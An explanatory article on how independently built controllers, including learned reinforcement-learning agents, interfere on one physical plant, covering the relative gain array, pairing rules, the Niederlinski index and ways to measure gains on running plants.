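# Independently built AI controllers on one physical system: how they interfere and how to prevent it

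## What happens when several controllers act on one physical system?

A controller is a device or program that reads a measurement and acts to keep it near a chosen value, such as a thermostat or the governor that holds a power-station turbine at speed. Engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant, whether it is a distillation column, a power line or a warehouse full of stock. Large plants usually have dozens or thousands of controllers, installed by different people at different times, and some of the newer ones follow rules that a computer learned from data. Because they all act on the same plant, each one changes the readings that the others respond to. Two controllers that work well alone can therefore work badly together, and in some cases they push the plant into swings that neither would cause alone.

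### A shower with one controller

A shower is enough to show the mechanism. *Analyzing the Shower Process* (Johnston, 2004) presents one to engineering students as a small chemical plant. A hot stream and a cold stream mix, and the flow and temperature of the mixture are the controlled variables. The value the bather wants for each is its target. The two valves are the actuators. A disturbance is anything that changes the flow or temperature without anyone choosing it, such as a hot supply that slowly cools.

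Suppose that only the temperature has a controller, and that it moves the cold valve. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target, moves the valve and measures again. This cycle is called feedback, or a control loop. Engineers call the loop closed when the controller sets the valve and open when a person sets it by hand. The gain is the final change in temperature per unit of valve movement. If 6 litres a minute of hot water at 60 °C mix with 4 litres a minute of cold water at 10 °C, the mix is at 40 °C. One more litre a minute of hot water raises that by about 2 degrees, and one more of cold lowers it by about 3.

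The simplest rule moves the valve in proportion to the error. In the next set of notes from the same course, on MIT OpenCourseWare, a controller setting of 1 turns a 10% error into a 10% valve change, and a setting of 2 turns it into a 20% change. Under this rule, the valve returns to its usual position when the error is zero, so if the hot supply has cooled permanently, the controller can hold the valve in a new position only while some error remains. Integral action fixes this by continuing to move the valve as long as there is any error.

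Strong corrections can cause oscillation when readings arrive late. Water takes a few seconds to travel from the valves to the showerhead, so a controller that makes a large change after every reading will keep correcting an error it has already corrected. The temperature overshoots in one direction, then in the other. The loop is stable if these swings shrink and unstable if they grow. Students at the University of Cambridge learn this on a shower heater, where stronger feedback improves control only up to a point and delayed measurements can make the loop unstable. The heater also has a maximum power, just as a valve has a fully open position. Engineers call an actuator at its limit saturated. Its controller keeps calculating corrections, but they no longer affect the plant, so the loop is in effect open.

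### The hidden loop

Now the flow has a controller too, which moves the hot valve. The bather raises the flow target from 10 to 11 litres a minute and leaves the temperature target at 40 °C. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume there is no delay and the controllers take turns, each removing its whole error in one move.

| Move | Hot (L/min) | Cold (L/min) | Flow (L/min) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
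| Start | 6.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 40.0 |
| Flow controller opens the hot valve | 7.00 | 4.00 | 11.00 | 41.8 |
| Temperature controller opens the cold valve | 7.00 | 4.67 | 11.67 | 40.0 |
| Flow controller closes the hot valve a little | 6.33 | 4.67 | 11.00 | 38.8 |
| Temperature controller closes the cold valve a little | 6.33 | 4.22 | 10.56 | 40.0 |

The flow controller corrected its error, but its valve also changed the temperature. The temperature controller, which has no connection to the flow controller, responded, and its response changed the flow again. This created a new flow error with the opposite sign. Each returning error is two-thirds the size of the one before, so after some unnecessary oscillation the pair settles at 6.6 litres of hot and 4.4 of cold.

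If the valves are swapped, so that the flow controller has the cold one and the temperature controller the hot one, the same method of correction makes the errors grow. The flow is first 1 litre short, then 1.5 over, then 2.25 short. On its sixth correction, the flow controller would have to close the cold valve further than it can go. Either controller would work perfectly with the other switched off. The two would also settle together, with the valves either way round, if each removed only a little of its error at every turn.

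Slowing down does not always help. Lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara's *Control of Multiple-Input, Multiple-Output (MIMO) Processes* trace the trouble to a third feedback loop, which exists only when both controllers are running. They also give its effect on the plant that controller 1 faces. Write g₁₁ for the gain from actuator 1 to variable 1, g₁₂ for the gain from actuator 2 to variable 1, and so on, and c₂ for the strength of controller 2, here a proportional one. In the steady state, controller 1 then acts on a plant with gain

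g₁₁ − g₁₂ · g₂₁ · c₂ / (1 + g₂₂ · c₂).

The first term is the direct path from actuator 1 to variable 1. The second is a hidden path, in which actuator 1 moves variable 2, controller 2 responds through actuator 2, and actuator 2 moves variable 1. The formula depends on the strength of controller 2, so retuning controller 2 changes the plant that controller 1 has to control, even if controller 1 stays the same.

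A textbook chapter titled *Interaction* works through a case where this matters a great deal. Every gain in it is 1 except g₁₂, which is 2, and each variable alone is easy to control. With controller 2 off, controller 1 works on a gain of 1 and responds well. At a strength of 0.8 for controller 2 the gain has dropped to 0.11, and loop 1 becomes sluggish. At 1 it is zero. At 1.6 it is −0.23, which means that opening actuator 1 now lowers the variable it used to raise. A controller with integral action then moves the wrong way, enlarges its error and keeps going, however gently someone has tuned it. (The chapter's text puts the instability already at 0.8, which looks like a slip, because its own equations keep the pair stable until the strength passes 1.)

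Interaction can also help. The same chapter describes a plant in which each variable alone is hard to control quickly, but two strong controllers together can do it easily. But the plant goes unstable as soon as one of the two loops drops out, and a saturated actuator is enough to cause this.

Two controllers can also interfere when they control the same variable. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* describes two motors that turn one shaft, each with its own controller and integral action. The speed depends only on the sum of the two torques, so the speed reading does not determine how the motors divide the work. If the two sensors disagree slightly, no speed brings both errors to zero, and the controllers keep adjusting in opposite directions. In the simulation on their slides, one motor ends up braking. They advise allowing only one integrator.

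### Controllers that learn their rule

All the controllers so far follow a formula that an engineer chose. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead writes a score, called the reward. For the shower, it might be minus the temperature error in each second, with a small deduction for every valve movement. The program tries actions, records the reward that follows, and adjusts its rule so that actions leading to a higher total over time become more likely. The resulting rule is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network that takes in readings and outputs valve positions. A controller that runs a policy is called an AI controller, or agent. Learning takes a very large number of trials, and the controller performs badly in the early ones, so developers usually train the policy in a simulator before connecting it to the real plant.

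The simulator may represent the other controllers as a fixed valve, as a copy of an old rule, or not at all, and that choice becomes part of the plant that the policy learns to control. In the textbook case above, a policy trained with controller 2 off would learn to control a plant with a gain of 1, but might then run on one with a gain of −0.23. Machine-learning researchers call such a mismatch between training and use a distributional shift, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts the actions and adaptations of other agents among its key sources. A policy is also harder to put into the formula than a proportional controller, because it may respond strongly to one reading and hardly at all to the next, so no single number gives its strength.

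### Three ways of being independent

Two AI controllers can be independent because their developers trained them separately, because they keep learning after deployment, or because they have different owners. All three reasons can apply to the same pair, but they have different remedies.

Controllers that are trained separately and then keep their policies fixed are the easiest to deal with. Together with the plant, they form a system whose behaviour does not drift unless the plant does, so an engineer can test them together and expect the results to hold. They can still clash badly. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on opposite driving conventions, one yielding to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The general models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in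 31 of 40. Because the experimenters deliberately chose conflicting conventions, the result shows how badly a mismatch can affect performance but is little evidence of how often one occurs.

When agents keep learning, their policies change over time, so each agent learns from a plant that the others are changing. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method that, under modest conditions, reliably finds the best policy when one agent uses it alone but can cycle endlessly when several do. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, also point out that once a model trains further on new data, nobody can guarantee that it will still give its old answers to old inputs. The results of a controller's acceptance test may therefore stop being valid within months.

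Who can fix interference between controllers depends on who owns them. If one company runs both shower controllers, it can measure all four gains, slow one loop down or swap the valves. If two companies run them, each may understand and be able to retune only its own half, and their aims may differ. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. With each tier, the organisation that deployed an agent can apply fewer of the available safeguards itself.

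### Where the question comes from

Process control is the branch of engineering that runs chemical plants, refineries and paper mills. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, engineers first controlled a few important variables, each with a loop of one sensor, one actuator and one controller, and then added more loops. *Interaction* reports that a single system sometimes has thousands. Engineers can treat most loops separately because the effects between them are negligible, but the effects do matter in systems such as boilers, paper machines, distillation towers, chemical reactors and air-conditioning. Trained AI agents are now used as controllers too, and several run part of the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

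Edgar Bristol, of the instrument maker Foxboro, proposed a way to measure the effect in *On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control* (1966). His measure, the relative gain, is the ratio of a loop's gain when the other loops are open to its gain when they hold their targets. It is 0.6 for the flow controller in the table above. A conference abstract, *A New Measure of Process Interaction in Time Domain Dynamics* (2013), credits Bristol with the first formal tool for plants with interacting control loops. Computers made it possible for a single central controller to take every interaction into account, but industry often kept separate controllers. Grosdidier (1986), in *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*, explained that chemical companies liked separate controllers because they have fewer settings to tune and cope better with failures, but that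 ignoring the links between them could lead to poor performance or even instability.

AI safety researchers took up a similar question much later. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues complained that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact. One of their seven risk factors is "destabilising dynamics", meaning feedback loops, cycles, chaos and sudden shifts among systems that adapt to one another. Their main example is the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms had made the crash worse but had not caused it. Hammond and colleagues write that such dynamics could also appear in power grids, but concede that most research so far concerns small, abstract games with simple agents. Darius and colleagues warn of a hypothetical scenario in which a mistake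 in a smart grid run by AI leads to a widespread blackout.

By 2026, broader reports had also taken up the concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats multi-agent risks as a separate category. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes "multi-agent stability" one of its principles. Its contributors ask organisations that deploy agents to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when each agent has already been found safe on its own. A process engineer would ask for much the same before closing a second loop. However, the companion report covers general-purpose agents, and Reid and colleagues cover only agents built on language models. They write that their framework may extend to narrower reinforcement-learning systems, but they do not claim that it does.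 For a trained policy controlling a steam valve, the tools that began with Bristol are still more developed.

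## How can the interaction between control loops be measured?

The formula for the hidden loop contains both of the gains that Bristol compared. With controller 2 off, c₂ is zero and controller 1 acts on a plant with gain g₁₁. As controller 2 gets stronger, c₂ / (1 + g₂₂ · c₂) gets closer to 1/g₂₂, and the gain approaches

g₁₁ − g₁₂ · g₂₁ / g₂₂.

No controller is infinitely strong, but integral action, which leaves no error once the plant has settled, has the same effect. The expression also follows from the plant alone. If actuator 1 moves by one unit, variable 2 changes by g₂₁, and actuator 2 has to move by −g₂₁/g₂₂ to undo the change. That movement adds −g₁₂ · g₂₁/g₂₂ to variable 1, on top of the direct effect g₁₁. The relative gain, written λ₁₁, is g₁₁ divided by this total:

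λ₁₁ = 1 / (1 − g₁₂ · g₂₁ / (g₁₁ · g₂₂)).

The relative gain depends only on the four gains of the plant, not on the strength of controller 2. For the case in *Interaction* where g₁₂ is 2 and every other gain is 1, the relative gain is 1/(1 − 2) = −1. Closing loop 2 therefore reverses the sign of the gain in loop 1 without changing its size.

For a plant with more loops, engineers put the gains in a matrix G, with a row for each variable and a column for each actuator, so that y = G·u. The inverse matrix answers the opposite question. Its entry in row j and column i is the distance that actuator j must move to raise variable i by one unit while every other variable stays on target. One divided by that entry is therefore the gain with all the other loops closed, and the relative gain is the entry of G times the matching entry of the inverse. For the whole table at once,

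RGA = G × (G⁻¹)ᵀ,

where × multiplies the two matrices element by element and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Every row and every column of the RGA adds up to 1, so with two loops one number fixes the other three.

### Mixing a soft drink

Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* applies the formula to a plant that mixes sugar and water to make 2 kg of drink a second, 20% of it sugar. One controller controls the total flow and another the sugar fraction. An extra 1 kg/s of either ingredient raises the total flow by 1 kg/s. Extra sugar at that rate raises the sugar fraction by 0.8/2 = 0.4, while extra water lowers it by 0.2/2 = 0.1.

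| | Sugar valve | Water valve |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to total flow | 1 | 1 |
| Gain to sugar fraction | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Relative gain for total flow | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relative gain for sugar fraction | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In a mixing process like this one, each stream's relative gain for the total flow is its share of that flow. Suppose the sugar valve controls the total flow. With the other controller off, an extra 1 kg/s of sugar raises the flow by 1 kg/s. With the other controller on, it adds 4 kg/s of water to keep the drink at 20% sugar, and the flow rises by 5 kg/s. The gain is five times as large, so the relative gain is 1/5. If the water valve controls the total flow, an extra 1 kg/s of water brings only 0.25 kg/s of sugar with it, the flow rises by 1.25 kg/s, and the relative gain is 0.8. Likewise, in the shower, hot water made up 60% of the flow and had a relative gain of 0.6.

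When two controllers take turns and each removes its whole error, the errors die out if λ is above 0.5 and grow if it is below. Each round multiplies the error by 1/λ − 1, which engineers call the relative interaction. In the shower, λ was 0.6, so the returning errors shrank to two-thirds of their size each round. With the valves swapped, λ was 0.4 and they grew by half. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (Svensen, Hørsholt and colleagues, 2026) uses the relative interaction to rank the possible loops in a cement plant.

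### What the values mean

One divided by the relative gain is the factor by which a loop's gain changes when the others start to hold their targets.

| Relative gain | Gain once the other loops are closed | Effect on a controller tuned alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | none |
| 0.8 | 1.25 times as large | slightly too strong |
| 0.2 | 5 times as large | far too strong |
| 3 | a third as large | sluggish |
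| −1 | same size, opposite sign | pushes the wrong way |

Lecture slides in NTNU's *Multivariable control using single loops* call relative gains below 1 potentially dangerous, because a loop that becomes stronger can start to oscillate. They use the phrase "fighting loops" for values above 1, where each controller undoes part of what the other has done and control becomes slow. Such loops can also become unstable. *Interaction* includes a plant with a relative gain of 3 in which either variable alone is easy to control quickly. With both loops closed, the plant still settles, but it becomes unstable when both controllers are made three times as strong. Values of 5 to 10 or more usually mean that the plant is hard to control with any arrangement of controllers. With a negative value, the gain reverses, so engineers avoid giving a controller that actuator.

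### The answer depends on speed

Each gain so far has been the final change after everything settles, but a controller that acts every few seconds acts again before then. To describe faster behaviour, engineers imagine moving an actuator up and down in a steady wave and comparing it with the resulting wave in the variable. The ratio of the waves' heights and the lag between them form the gain at that frequency, which engineers write as one complex number. The RGA formula stays the same, but it gives a separate table for each frequency.

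*Multivariable Feedback Control* gives an example in which checking the relative gain across frequencies changes the choice of arrangement. A large pressurised vessel, of the kind that separates oil and gas offshore, has one valve for the liquid and one for the vapour. The obvious arrangement is to let the liquid valve control the liquid volume and the vapour valve the pressure. The relative gain of this arrangement is 1 for both very slow and very fast changes, but much lower in between. At 0.01 radians per second, or about one cycle every ten minutes, it is about 0.25, while the crossed arrangement, with the vapour valve controlling the liquid, has about 0.75.

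The relevant figure depends on the delay in the plant, because a longer delay forces the controllers to work more slowly. The crossed arrangement works better when the delay is 5 seconds or more, but with a delay of 1 second the controllers can be fast enough for the obvious arrangement to work better. The steady state alone gives no reason to consider the crossed arrangement.

The book condenses the table into the RGA number, which adds up how far each entry is from its ideal value of 1 for a chosen pair and 0 everywhere else. For the drink, if the sugar valve controls the flow, each of the four entries is off by 0.8, so the RGA number is 3.2. If the water valve controls the flow, it is 0.8. For the vessel at 0.01 radians per second, it is about 3 for the obvious arrangement and about 1 for the crossed one. The RGA number also distinguishes a relative gain of −1 from an ideal 1, which look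 the same in plots that show only the size of each entry. However, it has to be recomputed for every arrangement, and a large plant has very many.

Some authors have objected that the relative gain array is useful only in the steady state, because perfect control is possible only there. Skogestad and Postlethwaite answer that its formula, G × (G⁻¹)ᵀ, is plain algebra and requires no assumptions about the controllers. They think its values matter most near the fastest speed at which a loop can still correct errors. They are right, but at such speeds the values only approximate the ratio of a loop's gain with the other loops off to its gain with them on.

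The relative gain array can favour different control arrangements at different frequencies, as it did for a plant in Karlsruhe that makes fuel from straw. Hofmann, Holz and Gröll, in *Relative Gain Array and Singular Value Analysis to Improve the Control*, computed the array for three valves that control two pressures and a gas flow. In the steady state it favoured the arrangement already in use, where the lowest relative gain was 0.77 at one operating point and 0.92 at another. Above about 0.01 radians per second it favoured swapping two of the valves, and the valves' delays of around two seconds can excite much higher frequencies. In simulation, with the same controller settings, the swap improved control of one pressure and left the other two variables about the same. Hofmann and colleagues report that the swap also succeeded on the real plant, but they plot only simulated results.

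### What the measure leaves out

The RGA suits plants with AI controllers for two reasons. It does not depend on units, because changing from litres to gallons multiplies an entry of G and divides the matching entry of the inverse by the same factor. It also depends only on the plant's gains, so engineers can compute it without a model of any controller, and retraining a neural network does not change it.

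Bristol's relative gain assumes, however, that the other controllers hold their targets. A policy whose reward trades comfort against energy cost may let its variable drift. If the policy still pushes that variable toward its target, then by the hidden-loop formula the real steady-state gain lies between Bristol's two extremes. If it pushes the wrong way, or also responds to other readings, the gain can fall outside them.

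The relative gain array (RGA) does not detect one-way effects. Suppose actuator 2 moves variable 1 twice as strongly as actuator 1 does, while actuator 1 has no effect on variable 2. Since g₂₁ is zero, the relative gain is exactly 1, the value for no interaction. Yet every move of controller 2 disturbs loop 1, and someone who checks only the RGA will not expect it. Loop 1's response does not affect loop 2, so the disturbance does not reinforce itself.

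A harder case is the plant in *Interaction* that two strong controllers can run together but that goes unstable when either drops out. Its steady-state relative gain is also exactly 1. One of its cross gains is zero in the steady state and grows as the signals change faster, so a steady-state table doesn't show the danger.

The formula also requires as many actuators as variables, since only a square matrix has an ordinary inverse. For other plants, engineers commonly use a generalised inverse instead. *On the Relative Gain Array (RGA) with Singular and Rectangular Matrices* (2018) shows that the usual generalised inverse does not preserve the properties people assume, so changing units can alter the result, and warns about safety-critical systems that rely on it.

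A gain is a single number only if the plant responds in proportion to its input, and few plants do. In one laboratory rig with four water tanks, the relative gain varies widely with the valve settings. Each of the rig's two pumps has a valve that sends part of its water to an upper tank, which drains into that pump's own lower tank, and the rest straight into the other pump's lower tank. *Dynamic Relative Gain Array Estimation using Local Polynomial Approximation Approach* (Kadhim, Birk and Castaño Arranz, 2016) gives the steady-state relative gain as a function of the two valve settings. It is 1.07 with both valves at 80%, 6.76 with both at 52%, and −0.07 with both at 20%. The pumps, tanks and controllers are the same in all three cases, so an RGA may no longer describe a plant after someone adjusts a valve.

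### Measuring the gains on a running plant

The classical way to measure the gains is the step test. Operators put the controllers in manual and wait for the plant to settle. They then move one actuator by a small amount, wait again, and divide the change in each variable by the size of the step. Each test fills one column of G, so they repeat it for every actuator.

The step size is partly a matter of negotiation. A practitioner interviewed in Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* wanted the largest possible step, so that its effect would stand out, but had to agree on the size with operators, who usually suggested a conservative one first. A step that is too large gives a different gain from a small one. The University of Maryland's *Steady State Gain Calculation*, an exercise on a simulated chemical plant, has students compare steps from 0.0001% to 5% in both directions to see which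 measurements are sensitive. In the simulated cement plant of Svensen and colleagues, one gain changed sign between steps of 0.5% and 1%, though this mattered little because the relative gain of that pair was only −0.01.

Step tests also take a long time. The slowest responses in the cement plant have time constants of more than 5 hours, so a variable needs most of a day to settle after each step, and there are six actuators to test. During the tests, the product may miss its specification. Svensen and colleagues note that cement plants often do not allow such tests without a detailed justification. They instead used a simulator with 755 differential equations and computed the RGA directly from the equations.

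Some loops cannot be opened. Without level control, a small change in inflow makes a tank overflow or run dry, so it never reaches a steady state to measure. In the Maryland exercise, three of the twelve actuators therefore control tank levels, and the gains of the other nine hold only for that choice of level controllers, one of fifteen reasonable choices the exercise lists.

Measurement errors affect relative gains most when the relative gains are large. A 1% error in one gain changes its relative gain λ by about (1 − λ)%. This is negligible at λ = 1.07, but about 18% in size at 19.4, the largest value in the cement plant's array. For plants with large relative gains, Ghosh's thesis on test design recommends exciting the actuators in every combination of directions, because stepping them separately shows their shared effect much better than the small difference between their effects. *Relative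 Gain Array for Norm-Bounded Uncertain Systems*, by Kariwala, Skogestad and Forbes, derives the worst relative gain that a given uncertainty in the gains allows, and the conditions under which its sign can change.

### When another controller stays on

A step test can give wrong gains that look plausible if another controller is still running. For example, suppose that in the textbook plant whose relative gain is −1, controller 2 belongs to another company and stays on, with integral action. When the engineer moves actuator 1 up by one unit, controller 2 cancels the effect on variable 2, so actuator 1 appears to have no influence on it. Variable 1 falls by 1 instead of rising by 1. Controller 2 has to be switched off before actuator 2 can be stepped, so that test gives the correct gains of 2 and 1. The engineer's gain matrix is now [−1, 2; 0, 1]. The zero makes the interaction look one-way,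 and the relative gain comes out as +1 instead of −1.

Routine operating records are no substitute for a test. If nobody changes a target and only disturbances move the plant, the strongest link in the data between actuator and variable is the controller's own rule. A proportional controller of strength K always sets the actuator u to −K·y, where y is the measured variable, so fitting y against u returns −1/K whatever the plant. *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the general result that, with enough noise, the estimated plant approaches minus the inverse of the controller. Lecture slides from Linköping University explain that feedback makes the current input depend on past noise, which biases the estimates from several methods that work well without feedback.

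*Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that neural networks trained directly on such records can also miss the true plant, even with infinite data. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) instead fits its model to an outside signal that is independent of the noise, such as a deliberate change of target. This greatly reduces the bias but eliminates it only if the plant is linear.

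Deliberate target changes also solve the problem for steady-state gains. In *Calculation of steady-state gains for multivariable systems from closed-loop steady-state data*, McIntosh and Mahalec (1991) leave every controller on, change the targets, and wait until the plant settles. Each change supplies one set of actuator movements and one set of variable movements, and G must map the first to the second. With two loops, two different changes are enough to solve for all four gains. The existing controllers can be good or bad as long as the plant settles, so the method should also work with a trained policy that nobody can interpret. Many plants already switch between product grades, and those switches provide usable data. An exercise solution from the University of Edinburgh, *Answer to Question 2*, calculates the same RGA from runs that held the other actuator constant and from runs that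 held the other variable constant.

If the two controllers have different owners, the owners must cooperate to use this method. Each can change its own target, but neither can find all four gains without the other's actuator readings and at least one change on the other's side.

### Newer ways to estimate it

Kadhim and colleagues estimate the relative gain at each frequency directly from data, without first choosing a model of the plant. They move both pumps of the four-tank rig randomly at the same time, instead of stepping them one at a time, and calculate error bounds for the estimate. From the same 83 minutes of simulated data, an older method gave a range of 0.62 to 1.55 for the relative gain at one frequency, while theirs gave 1.00 to 1.06. On the real tanks, their method gave 0.995 to 1.24, which still means little interaction. At higher frequencies, the crossed arrangement became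 preferable, as in the vessel.

They also compared their figures with a nonlinear version of the relative gain, which uses the full equations of the plant. With the valves at 52%, the ordinary formula gives 6.76 and the nonlinear one gives −2.27, so even the sign differs. Their estimates from data were 3.4 for very slow changes and 0.11 for fast ones, and no single number describes this setting well.

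Other extensions try to account for response speed in a single table. Wittenmark and Salgado (2002), in *Hankel-Norm Based Interaction Measure for Input-Output Pairing*, build an index from the full dynamic response of each pair. McAvoy, Chen and colleagues, in *A new approach to defining a dynamic relative gain*, derive theirs from an optimal controller and give two examples in which the traditional RGA recommends the wrong pairs. Both methods need a dynamic model of the plant, which the simple version does not. *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control* (2025), a review of ways to divide a plant among several controllers, describes a less demanding compromise. It averages the response to a step with weights that fade over a chosen time, so the user can set the relevant time scale.

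The RGA is also used in work on learned controllers. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) averages the gains of a simulated reactor over three repetitions and uses the RGA to decide which actuator the learned controller should use for which variable. *Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) tests language models and classical methods at tuning controllers on four simulated plants, and reports that the RGA predicted where simple tuning would fail. On the hardest plant, a four-tank system with a relative gain of −0.06, tuning each loop separately scored 28.6 (lower is better), compared with 22.7 for no control. The best method scored 11.1.

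Four plants are a small sample, and the explanation does not quite fit the hardest one. Each row of the RGA adds up to 1, so the crossed arrangement of that plant has a relative gain of 1.06, which is nearly ideal, and the controllers that Shu and colleagues tuned already used that arrangement. The failure more likely came from the plant's dynamics and from the conflicting targets the researchers deliberately set, one level up and the other down, neither of which is included in a steady-state relative gain.

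## Which controller should be given which actuator?

Once engineers know the gains, they choose a pairing, meaning which controller moves which actuator. Two variables and two actuators allow 2 pairings, three of each allow 6, and five of each allow 120, so engineers need a quick way to discard the bad ones. They can use the RGA. Swapping two actuators only swaps two columns of the table, so a single calculation covers every pairing.

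### Two rules and an index

*Multivariable Feedback Control* mainly recommends choosing pairs of actuators and variables with a relative gain close to 1 at the speed at which the loops have to correct errors, and avoiding pairs with a negative relative gain in the steady state. It also recommends choosing an actuator that affects its variable with little delay, usually one that is physically close.

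The rule against negative values can settle the matter alone. The book lists these steady-state relative gains for a fluid catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol:

| | Actuator 1 | Actuator 2 | Actuator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 1.50 | 0.99 | −1.48 |
| Variable 2 | −0.41 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Variable 3 | −0.08 | −0.95 | 2.03 |

Actuator 1 has only one positive entry, so it has to control variable 1. Actuator 2 then has to control variable 2, because its entry for variable 3 is negative, and actuator 3 gets variable 3. Looking only for values near 1 could lead to pairing actuator 2 with variable 1, where its entry is 0.99, but that would leave actuator 1 with only negative entries.

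The two rules can conflict. In the pressurised vessel described earlier, the crossed arrangement worked better when the delay was long, but it depends more on both controllers staying on. Its steady-state relative gain is 0, which means that the liquid valve alone has no lasting effect on the pressure and can hold it only while the other controller is working.

In the simulated cement plant of Svensen and colleagues, the RGA paired a flow of cooling air with the temperature of the clinker, the half-finished cement, which was close to what the engineers had already chosen. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, the RGA paired the cooling temperature with the product concentration and the inflow with the volume in the tank.

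The Niederlinski index is a second check. It divides the determinant of the gain matrix by the product of the paired gains:

NI = det G / (g₁₁ · g₂₂ · … · gₙₙ),

with the columns in an order that puts the paired gains on the diagonal. For two loops the determinant is g₁₁ · g₂₂ − g₁₂ · g₂₁, and the index is exactly 1 divided by the relative gain, so it adds nothing. With three or more loops the two can disagree, and a negative value of either is a warning. Skogestad and Morari (1988), in *Variable Selection for Decentralized Control*, give a distillation column with four loops whose relative gains are all positive (0.41, 0.45, 0.17 and 0.04) but whose index is −18.65. They also give a plant with three loops and a harmless-looking index of 0.48, in which one loop has a relative gain of −2.5.

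*Pairing Criteria for Decentralized Control of Unstable Plants* (Hovd and Skogestad, 1994) explains the disagreement. The relative gain of a loop equals the index of the plant without that loop, divided by the index of the whole plant. If both indices are negative, the relative gain is positive and engineers can miss the problem. They can avoid this by also computing the index for every subset of the loops. For the cracker, the recommended pairing has an index of 0.97, and the index is also positive for every pair of loops.

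### A constructed example

A small constructed plant shows why a negative relative gain matters. Its two actuators, u₁ and u₂, act on two variables, y₁ and y₂, which stand for the distances from their targets:

y₁ = u₁ + 2·u₂

y₂ = 2·u₁ + u₂

The gain matrix is G = [1, 2; 2, 1]. The plant settles instantly, a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short. Both controllers have integral action. Controller 1 changes u₁ at the rate −k₁·y₁ and controller 2 changes u₂ at the rate −k₂·y₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the controllers' speeds.

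Each loop is stable on its own at any positive speed. If actuator 2 stands still, controller 1 moves u₁ until y₁ is zero and then stops. But the relative gain of this pairing is 1/(1 − 4) = −1/3, and the two loops never settle when they run together. Suppose u₁ is 1 too high and u₂ is 1 too low, so that y₁ = −1 and y₂ = 1. Because y₁ is too low, controller 1 raises u₁ further, and because y₂ is too high, controller 2 lowers u₂ further. The errors grow even though each controller responds correctly to its own reading.

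The algebra shows that no choice of positive speeds avoids this. Together, the controllers change the actuators at the rate −K·G·u, where

K·G = [k₁, 2k₁; 2k₂, k₂].

For two loops, the errors die out exactly when the sum of the diagonal entries, k₁ + k₂, and the determinant are both positive. The determinant is k₁·k₂ − 4·k₁·k₂ = −3·k₁·k₂, which is negative whenever both speeds are positive, so slowing the controllers down delays the runaway but doesn't prevent it.

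If the controllers swap actuators, controller 1 moves u₂ to control y₁ and controller 2 moves u₁ to control y₂. The relative gain becomes 4/3 and the matrix becomes [2k₁, k₁; k₂, 2k₂]. Its diagonal sum is 2(k₁ + k₂) and its determinant is 3·k₁·k₂, so the pair is stable at all positive speeds. In a real plant, which takes time to respond, the swapped pairing is stable only if the controllers are slow enough. The original pairing is still unstable at every positive speed in any stable plant with these steady-state gains.

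### How an agent could learn the wrong sign

In the original pairing, each controller passes its test alone, but the plant runs away soon after someone turns on both, so the clash is obvious. An agent that trains while the other loop is running can cause a failure that stays hidden much longer.

Suppose an agent replaces controller 2 and learns while controller 1 is running. It raises u₂ by 1 and holds it there. At first, y₂ rises by 1 and y₁ rises by 2. Controller 1 then lowers u₁ by 2 to bring y₁ back to its target, which lowers y₂ by 4. The agent's final gain is therefore 1 − 4 = −3. If its reward depends on accuracy over a long enough period, it learns to raise u₂ when y₂ is too high, the opposite of what an agent training alone would learn. This makes k₂ negative in the equations.

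With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = −0.5, the diagonal sum is 0.5 and the determinant is 1.5, so the pair is stable. An error oscillates about once every five units of time, and each swing is about a quarter of the size of the one before. Problems can arise when controller 1 changes.

| Speed of controller 1 | Speed of agent 2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | errors die out |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | swings grow |
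| 0 (switched off or saturated) | −0.5 | y₂ runs away |
| 1 | 0 (switched off) | y₁ settles, nobody controls y₂ |

If controller 1 slows to below 0.5, the diagonal sum turns negative. If it stops, the agent alone pushes y₂ away from its target, and the error doubles about every 1.4 units of time. Controller 1 could stop because an operator switches it to manual, its valve saturates, or its owner takes it out for an hour to install a better controller. None of these events involves a fault in the agent, and testing the two controllers together would not have revealed the runaway.

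More training with controller 1 running would not help. Training with controller 1 sometimes on and sometimes off would expose the agent to the problem, but no integral controller with a fixed sign can solve it, because y₂ needs a positive k₂ when controller 1 is off and a negative k₂ when it is on. A policy with some memory might detect whether controller 1 is on and switch accordingly. It is more reliable to compute the relative gain, which is −1/3 here, before training and swap the actuators.

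All this is inferred from the theory of fixed integral controllers. A trained policy may not behave like one, and how quickly controller 1 responds during training would affect which sign the agent learns.

### What a negative pairing always costs

A theorem that Grosdidier, Morari and Holt proved in 1985 shows that the example is typical. It applies to a plant that is stable without control and has integral action in every loop. According to the version in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, if a loop has a negative steady-state relative gain, at least one of these statements is true:

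- The whole system is unstable.
- The loop with the negative relative gain is unstable by itself.
- The system becomes unstable when that loop is switched off.

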